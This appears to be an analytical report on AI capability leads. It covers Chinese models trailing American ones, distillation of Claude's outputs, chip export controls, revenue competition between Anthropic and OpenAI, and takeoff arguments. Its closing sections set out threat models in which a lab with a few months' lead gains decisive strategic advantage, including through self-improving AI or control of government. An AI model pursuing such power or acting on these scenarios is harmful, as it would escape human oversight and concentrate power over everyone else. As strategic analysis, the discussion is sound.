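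Even 37 days is probably too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but it is long enough to collect another model's answers for the last stage of training, especially if a developer can redirect its traffic as quickly as MiniMax did. The timing is therefore good evidence against Kimi K3 being mainly a copy of Fable 5, but not against Fable 5 having played a smaller part.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation of IP theft and that some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. The public evidence is indirect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the model's weak cyber scores to possible training on Claude, which blocks many cyber requests. But GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored even lower on a test of writing software exploits,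 at 24.4% against Kimi K3's 32.2%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3's result may therefore just reflect the general weakness of Chinese models on hard cyber tasks.

Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne.

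### How much distillation helps

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The number of exchanges a developer had with Claude is a poor guide to its success. MiniMax had over 80 times as many as DeepSeek, but the open-weight models that came closest to the frontier in 2026 were from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Some exchanges may be far more valuable than others, and the counts include only those Anthropic detected.

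Better evidence comes from experiments in which the teacher model is known. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, they matched models with several orders of magnitude more pretraining compute in mathematics, but only several times more on graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI thinks this difference is a reason not to rely on any one benchmark. To set an upper bound on the compute saving across a broader set of tests, it uses Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation that beat others of its size with a sixth of the data.

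Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation doesn't take much data, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. That would be about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges, which is plausible for long coding tasks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, thinks this amount of data could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training.

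A saving of this size would explain much of how Kimi K2.5 caught up. If progress is threefold a year, a follower can make up a factor of only 1.7 in 173 days. Kimi K2.5 made up a factor of 11.4, so everything else together must have contributed a factor of about 6.8. That is consistent with a saving of "several times", though copied methods, a better design and benchmark tuning presumably helped too.

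Distillation also has limits that more data can't remove. A small student loses much of what its teacher can do. On the AIME mathematics exam, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Students also tend to be worse than their teachers at recalling facts. A developer that wants strong reasoning in many settings probably still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself, which takes compute.

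### Chips and the cost of larger models

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers have partly avoided this restriction by renting American chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Anyone supplying American chips to a data centre abroad now needs an export licence if the centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than that of about 750 H100s. At that limit, a centre with chips like DeepSeek's would need about five months to repeat V3's final training run, which took DeepSeek less than two months. V3 is a 2024 model with less than a quarter of Kimi K3's parameters.

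The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies, that Moonshot might need at least a year to bring out a major model without any overseas computing power, instead of its usual six months. It also says that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The sources are anonymous, and the plans may well change.

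The formula gives a rough idea of what tighter export controls could do. If a follower's shortage of compute doubles, the wait grows by ln(2)/ln(g) years. That is 7.6 months with g at 3, but only seven weeks with g at 170, the rate that would explain Kimi K2.5. Forecasts about export controls therefore depend heavily on why followers have been so fast. A bigger shortage will set them back badly if distillation and copying give them only a one-off reduction in the compute they need, but it will hardly matter if they can keep reducing that need at the faster rate.

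The compute gap does not seem to have changed much so far. Epoch AI thinks this is why the capability gap has been fairly stable, but that both gaps could widen as American companies build data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, which did not happen. It also argued that the real American advantage was total computing capacity, and that advantage remains.

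Chinese developers are also trying to do more with the chips they have. While GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai said that a new design lets it perform like models with 2 to 3 trillion. Ten days after the release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in Raschka's ranking.

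Even developers that can get enough chips have to pay for them. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026. He expected the effect on their models to appear three to nine months later.

### Blocking distillation

Anthropic has built systems that look for large numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. It also shares what it finds with other developers, checks some kinds of account more strictly, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. This seems to be having some effect, as one of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards were partly why GLM-5.5 was delayed.

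Followers can switch to another teacher model, however. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The switch may slow Moonshot only a little, since Google's best model in October was only about five weeks behind the frontier. And Meta can't monitor what people do with Muse Spark Open once they download it.

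More drastically, leaders can keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Anthropic paused releases of new frontier models for safety reasons, but the pause would also prevent followers from training on the outputs of a better model for as long as it lasts.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that depends on the United States. The second part comes from sources such as smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and researchers who return to China. If a plan to slow AI development held back American developers, followers that depend on their models would have less to learn from and might slow down too. The paper singles out distillation as plausibly important and relatively easy to stop. Lambert disagrees about its importance, and expects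 that changes such as new regulation would not decide who is ahead.

### Data from real users

Lambert gives more weight to the tasks and feedback that developers get from the many people who do their daily work with agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which followers can't easily copy. Developers can see from the tasks where a model fails, and they could use the feedback directly in reinforcement learning. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate.

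Open-weight developers get less of this information because customers who run a model on their own computers don't have to send anything back. Some Chinese models are widely used. Xiaomi's MiMo series accounted for nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter within a year of its launch, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). But when another company hosts an open-weight model, that company receives the requests, and the developer may learn nothing from them.

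### Could Chinese models fall nine months behind?

In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and the action against distillation. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a maximum of 14, so a nine-month lag would be within the past range on that measure. On Raschka's measure, however, nine months would be about three times the lag in early December.

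Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. If no Chinese developer released anything better, the lag would reach nine months in early June 2027. If Moonshot's major releases are 12 months apart, Kimi K4 would arrive in mid-2027, so Moonshot alone could plausibly fall that far behind. Chinese developers as a group would do so only if GLM-5.5 were very late or disappointing and no other company beat a model from the previous autumn.

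Gul argues that this is unlikely because China has dozens of companies making competitive models, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi. If one stumbles, another can take its place. If four equally good developers each release a major model once a year, evenly spaced, the group has a new best model every three months. One of Gul's examples is the food-delivery company Meituan, which released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, and it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter by the end of the month.

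The weakness in this argument is that the new measures affect many of these companies at once. Having many developers protects well against one company's bad luck or bad decisions, but less well against a chip shortage that affects them all. LongCat shows that a developer can do without Nvidia, but its popularity on OpenRouter may owe as much to its price as to its ability.

Past forecasts are a reason for caution about both overstating and understating the lead. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. Kimi K3 did shrink the lead in general capability, but it scored low on the exploit test, so it hardly refuted Amodei's estimate.

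Lambert was surprised that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. He still expects the American closed developers to draw clearly ahead, mainly because of money and data from real use, while open-weight developers keep up on established benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, China may make enough of its own chips. Epoch AI also quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying the gap may be widening.

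A Chinese lag of around nine months at some point in 2027 seems quite possible, particularly just before a delayed release. It is harder to predict whether the lag would stay that long, because that would require the controls to hold and Chinese developers to find no cheaper way to make progress. Epoch AI also suggests that leaders may use their larger stocks of chips to run more AI systems that do research than followers can. In April 2026, it thought the benefit was noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years. The lag could then widen even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

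## Whether capability leads became lasting market advantage

A capability lead that lasts only months can still be very valuable if the customers it attracts stay after rivals catch up. A market advantage counts as lasting if the company keeps its share of users, revenue or profit after the capability lead that produced it ends. Profit is the hardest of these to keep, because a company with enough investor money can keep its users and revenue for years by selling below cost.

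### ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, when no other company had a model as good as GPT-4. By October 2025, ChatGPT had over 800 million, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026, though that figure covers all the company's products.

OpenAI's audience grew about twelvefold, mostly after it lost sole first place in early 2024. But OpenAI still had the top-scoring model most of the time until June 2026, so the summer of 2026 is a better test of whether it could keep its users without the lead. Anthropic held first place on the ECI for about 90 days that summer, and OpenAI had been showing advertisements in ChatGPT since February, which made many users furious, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).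 Yet Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic* puts ChatGPT at more than a billion weekly users that August.

Most of these people don't pay. OpenAI had just over 100 million paying users at the end of September, about 8% of its weekly users, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg's figures. Someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes has little reason to switch when another company's model scores three points higher on an index, so OpenAI's audience probably reflects habit and a familiar name more than the quality of its newest model.

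Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, up from the 650 million that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in October 2025. Google had seldom led the ECI, but it can put Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month, so Gemini's audience is smaller than ChatGPT's. Both audiences grew by roughly half in less than a year, so Google hardly closed the gap.

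### How Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue | First on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | OpenAI |
| April–June | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | OpenAI until 9 June, then Anthropic |
| July–September | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | Anthropic until early September, then OpenAI |

The Anthropic figures match the documents it filed before going public, as described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The OpenAI figures come from what it told investors, as reported in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

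Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. OpenAI's was about $3.8 billion, if its revenue grew 2.6-fold over the following year, as 金融界 reports. By that estimate, OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue fell from about 73% to 37% in twelve months, although OpenAI had the top-scoring public model for roughly two-thirds of that time.

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, which exaggerates Anthropic's lead. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But the difference in method would have to account for 41% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue for the two companies to be equal.

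SemiAnalysis credits Anthropic's growth to its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic launched it in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a version of Codex in April. OpenAI's models sometimes scored higher, as GPT-5.2 did in late 2025, but customers were buying the model together with the software around it, and Codex was still comparatively crude. Anthropic had rarely competed for the top scores on reasoning tests.

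This seems to mean that Anthropic did have a lead in doing long programming tasks reliably, and that the popular tests measured it poorly. It could also mean, though this seems less likely, that capability leads matter little to business customers.

The third quarter of 2026 fits the second explanation. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%, even though Anthropic led the ECI for most of the quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' in practical use. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and Fable had problems over data retention. Seasonal changes in demand may also have contributed. Anthropic still added more revenue than OpenAI that quarter, $5.4 billion to $3.3 billion, but it had been ahead for only two quarters, too short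 a time to call its position lasting.

### Counting business customers

The best public series on business customers comes from Ramp, an expense-management company that can see which AI suppliers its clients pay.

| Date | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| Mid-2026 | 39.5% | 42.4% |

The figures are from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* and *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic's share was below 1% in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat.

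Ramp's index is based on corporate card and invoice payments, which are better evidence than survey answers. But The Decoder points out that the index shows only whether a company pays a supplier, not how much, and that Ramp's clients are mostly American. A firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. Models that a company downloads and runs itself don't appear in the index.

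Anthropic gained 20 percentage points between October and April, while OpenAI lost only 3.5, so most of Anthropic's new customers probably either had never paid OpenAI or kept paying it. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, found that 16% of businesses were paying for both, twice the share a year earlier. Kharazian offers two explanations. Engineers and sales teams may prefer different models, in which case the overlap will last. Alternatively, companies may be trying Anthropic as a second supplier before settling on one, in which case much of the current revenue could still shift between the two.

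### What holds customers and what lets them leave

When a business uses Claude or ChatGPT every day, its staff write reusable instructions, connect the company's files and learn the quirks of one product, all of which is awkward to transfer to another. Anthropic also rents out a system for running customers' agents, for eight cents an hour on top of the usual charges, and moving agents off that system is harder than sending a request to a different model.

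Large companies also find it easier to buy through suppliers they already have. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud services, and the consulting firm Deloitte has given more than 470,000 employees access to it. Trust matters too. Mozilla notes that closed developers usually include security certification, compliance with health-privacy law and a promise not to keep customers' data, which a company running its own model has to arrange itself.

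Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to Sacra, which suggests that customers' ties to the company are fairly strong. But the increase also reflects very rapid growth in the use of agents, and it would be large even if many customers were also giving work to OpenAI.

Contracts do less to keep customers from leaving. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, or about ten weeks' sales at the third-quarter rate. This figure may be somewhat low, because accounting rules let companies leave out some short contracts and usage fees. But 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges, which customers can reduce at any time without cancelling a contract.

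Switching is also technically easy. Most models accept and return text in much the same way, and services such as OpenRouter let a developer change model by editing one setting. Anthropic published a standard method for connecting models to outside tools and data, which rivals' models can also use. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents minimal and says Codex does the same tasks more cheaply.

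A supplier can also drive its customers away by competing with them. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product. Such losses could matter more as Anthropic sells more finished products, because its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

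### Prices at similar capability

Customers have had good reasons to look around, because several developers have offered similar capability for much less money.

| Cheaper model | Compared with | Difference in capability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 1 September 2026 | Best closed model | 3 points lower on the Intelligence Index | 60% |
| Best open-weight model, 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 points lower on the Intelligence Index | 30% |
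| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Level on the Intelligence Index | About 40% per task |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 points higher on the ECI | 40% |

Mozilla made the comparisons with open-weight models. Those comparisons and the last row use list prices per token, which can be misleading because some models write several times as much text as others to finish the same task.

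The last row covers only Anthropic's products. Sacra lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around the start of September. By 23 October, Epoch AI rated Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.1, so the higher price for that level of general capability had lasted less than two months.

Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year on average. A company that had kept selling only GPT-4 would have lost almost all its pricing power.

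In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first list-price increase by an open-weight developer, and it suggests that some earlier prices were too low to last. Revenue can grow even when prices fall. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but higher usage brought in roughly ten times as much.

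### How much work goes to open-weight models

The available measures of open-weight use give wildly different answers, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla and SlashData survey, 2026 | Developers who use open-weight models | 79%, against 71% for closed models |
| OpenRouter, August 2026 | Requests passing through one marketplace | DeepSeek overtook Google, first for the previous 51 weeks |
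| Ramp, June 2026 | AI-buying businesses that pay a platform hosting many models | 5.8%, up from 4.5% in January |

Mozilla's survey covered about 1,400 developers worldwide, half of whom used both open-weight and closed models. It measured how many developers use open-weight models, but not how much they use them. Developers got open-weight models into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough, while 27% mentioned the cost of running them. Those who had given up on open-weight models mostly cited the difficulty of operating them. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so a finding unfavorable to open-weight models probably deserves some trust.

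OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service for comparing models, so they are more likely than most to try cheap ones. SemiAnalysis reports that another host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice as many as OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. OpenAI's volume had presumably grown by August, so the comparison is weak evidence of who was ahead.

Ramp treats hosting platforms as an imperfect stand-in for the use of open-weight and Chinese models. The businesses that pay for these platforms are the heaviest AI users, with median spending of $248 per employee in June, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that buy AI. Of the businesses paying for hosting platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. At least through June, cheap models seem to have let these companies do more with AI rather than replace their main supplier.

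### The House chairmen's report on Chinese models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists price, customisation and near-frontier performance as the reasons companies adopt these models, and finds that no American open-weight model matches their combination of price and performance.

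Investigators obtained documents and briefings from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what they learned:

- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash**, the food-delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
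- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's. This became public only when an independent developer worked it out.

The chairmen compare US companies' use of Chinese models with the spread of cheap network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, and the chairmen warn that removing the models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, and to help buyers find out which models a product contains.

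DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash thought replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, might take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The three companies were chosen because they use Chinese models, so they can't show how common such use is, and the committee says much of it is hard to track.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, even though Alibaba's models do a large amount of work for Airbnb. The chairmen argue that the developers are now turning to making money, for example through stricter licences for large commercial users. But a company can keep using a model it has already downloaded, so a new licence would affect only customers who want the next version. The developer would have to keep improving its models to profit from the licence.

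### Revenue without much profit

Neither of the two American companies that lead in revenue is reliably profitable yet. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 the quarter before. In 2025, it lost about $38.5 billion, according to audited documents described in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

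Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. The company mainly blames the high price of computing power bought at short notice. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donations and payment in shares, fell from 19% to 15%.

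The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of the business, because most of it reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for Anthropic shares. Accountants record that rise as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year.

Anthropic's spending commitments better show how much its market position has to be worth. It has agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $447.5 billion is due before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, and the rest runs to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic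 Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected computing payments.

Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, and retaining its current customers would not be enough. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a bad year or two. But it has committed to payments for almost two decades, and its customers can move most of their work elsewhere within weeks.

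### Are models becoming a commodity?

In a commodity market, buyers don't care which supplier they use, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of production. SemiAnalysis describes the fear that AI models are becoming a commodity, and that the leading laboratories' profit margins will collapse if open-weight models stay good enough at a fraction of the price. The price of GPT-4's abilities fell threefold each year, and DoorDash could easily replace most of its Chinese models. Both look very much like signs of a commodity market.

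The opposing view is that a lead of a few months is enough to earn most of the money. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms combined earn a tenth as much from AI.

Both views can be right about different work. In Interconnects, Lambert expects open-weight models to win a growing share of repetitive automation, such as sorting documents. Once a cheap model does such a task reliably, a better model adds nothing. He expects knowledge workers who bring their assistant a new problem every hour to keep using closed models, because these tend to be more robust than open-weight models with similar test scores. If so, any particular ability would become a commodity within a year or so, while most spending moved to whatever the newest models had just made possible.

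That account fits the figures, but it doesn't prove that the revenue comes from the capability lead. American buyers may distrust Chinese suppliers, and the closed developers also have better products, more salespeople and established reputations. Chinese firms' low income partly reflects their decision to give their best models away. A clearer test would be whether customers still paid several times more for Claude or ChatGPT in a year when an open-weight model matched the closed ones at long, varied work. If they did, the premium would have to come from something other than capability.

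### A strong group with insecure members

Market power looks far more durable for the leading companies as a group than for any one of them. OpenAI's share of its combined revenue with Anthropic fell from almost three-quarters to little more than a third in a year, and Anthropic's growth then slowed sharply within a quarter. The revenue mostly moved between the leading companies or came from new spending. Even among businesses with access to hundreds of cheaper models, nearly all kept paying OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

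New companies have joined the group before. Anthropic went from under 1% of Ramp's businesses to first place in less than three years, starting when OpenAI had both the best model and the best-known product. But computing was a much smaller expense when Anthropic began that rise. It spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. To repeat that rise at the 2026 rate of spending, a newcomer would need customers or investors willing to pay about 90 times what Anthropic spent in 2023, every year.

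## How long a lead would have to be to give decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, would let its holder dominate the world. A company can earn more than its rivals without having any power over them. Whether a lead of a few months could be enough for a decisive advantage depends on how fast AI is improving at the time and how long the leader needs to turn better AI into power.

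### Bostrom's six technology races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the usual lag between rival projects with the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader completes its takeoff before any rival begins one.

He took his lags from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union, and called the figures very approximate.

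| Technology | Leader | Lag of the other country (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Launching a satellite | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Launching a person into space | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that rivals typically lag by a few months to a few years. He therefore expected only one project to go through a takeoff that lasted days or weeks, and several to go through one that lasted many years. For anything in between, he thought either outcome was possible. The leading AI companies have been closer together than most of these rivals were, since another company has typically matched the best public model after about three months.

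Spying, public information and simply knowing that a technology was possible often helped the country that was behind. But Bostrom thought copying might get harder if a follower fell too far behind to understand or use the leader's advances.

### Why the last few months could matter most

Even if two projects go through a takeoff at the same time, the leader may win decisively if progress speeds up towards the end. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and one project starts six months before the other:

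1. For nine months, people still do most of the work of improving the AI.
2. The AI then reaches the "crossover", where it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined.
3. Three months later, it is far beyond human ability.

The leader finishes in month 12, and the follower reaches crossover in month 15. With a three-month lead, the follower would reach crossover in month 12, just as the leader finished. With a one-month lead, it would reach crossover in month 10, and the two projects would overlap in the fastest phase for two months. In this example, the lead needs to be at least as long as the three-month final phase, not the whole year.

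Bostrom also gives a simple equation for the speed of a takeoff:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the AI's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is how hard the AI is to improve. In one of his cases, people supply a constant effort c, the AI adds effort equal to its intelligence from the crossover onwards, and improvement gets easier as the AI gets smarter (R = 1/I). The equation becomes dI/dt = I(c + I). After the crossover, an AI whose intelligence had been doubling every 18 months takes 7.5 months to double it again, and is a thousand times more intelligent in just under 18 months.

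The table shows this case for a leader and a follower that reaches each stage four months later. A value of 1 is the level at the crossover.

| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 17.5 | 51 | 5.3 | 9.7 |

The lag is four months in every row, but the leader goes from slightly better than the follower to almost ten times better. Bostrom meant the equation only as an illustration, and nobody knows how R behaves around or above human level. If improvements get much harder to find, growth slows and the gap widens more slowly.

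### Christiano's case for gradual, shared progress

In 2018, Christiano argued against such a breakaway. He expected a "slow takeoff", meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extremely fast by historical standards.

Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first, and that a somewhat worse version of general AI would have almost as big an effect on the world. By the time one project has an extremely powerful system, its rivals should have slightly weaker ones, and the world will already have changed a great deal. He acknowledged that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to this pattern.

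He thought the best argument on the other side was that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, so AI might also become far more useful after crossing some threshold. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that progress may look smooth afterwards, when people know which measure to plot, even if it didn't look smooth to anyone living through it. The ECI frontier has risen fairly steadily, but a steady average can hide sudden changes in a single skill, such as the jumps in cyber ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

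A 2014 discussion led by KatjaGrace considered the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that overpowering the main armies might be enough, without outproducing everyone. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant company's assets by force.

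AI companies have since grown much larger. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, but it would still have to grow almost 1,500-fold to match a world economy of $100 trillion.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports researcher Tom Davidson's prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. If progress were steady, a company three months behind would have AI that could do about 93% of jobs when the leader's AI could do them all. That doesn't seem like a decisive advantage, unless the remaining 7% included the research that produces the next advance.

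### Kokotajlo's reply, and his correction

Christiano has described the future as being like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that description and argued that one project could still end up able to take over the world:

1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
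2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as those 30 years.
3. Leads of this length are common in technology.
4. A project could keep or extend its lead for a few years by keeping its discoveries secret.

He put the chance of this in a slow takeoff at 30% or more. The shortest of these leads is 0.3 years, or about 3.6 months. If progress were 100 times faster, even the four months by which open-weight models trailed in early 2026 would be long enough.

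The first step is the hardest to defend for the nuclear age. A country with the weapons of 2026 could not safely conquer the world of 1996, which had thousands of nuclear warheads. Kokotajlo's examples come mostly from naval history, air combat and colonial conquest, where the weaker side had no comparable weapons.

The fourth step answers the common objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's simple model, it would not, because the leader can use everything that others publish as well as its own secret discoveries, while nobody else can use the leader's secrets. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology secret but failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought that a single AI project could keep secrets much more easily than a national economy, and would need to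 do so for only a few years.

He later realized that this step confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader's secret discoveries are worth three months of progress at today's pace. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, rivals can make the same discoveries in about nine days. To stay three months ahead, the leader needs ten times as many secrets. That would be difficult if, say, 90% of its new ideas came from public research that its rivals could also use.

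Kokotajlo therefore withdrew the original argument, though he still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if a project could keep it. He reported that Christiano considered a decisive advantage plausible for a major country, but not for something as small as a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the US government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and other means.

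### Four months at ten times today's pace

The lag in months can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. At the 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI measured, a follower four months behind trails by almost five points. If both companies progressed ten times as fast and the follower still reached each level four months after the leader, the gap would be 47 points, or 40 months of progress at today's rate. That is about the distance from GPT-4, which scores 126, to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026.

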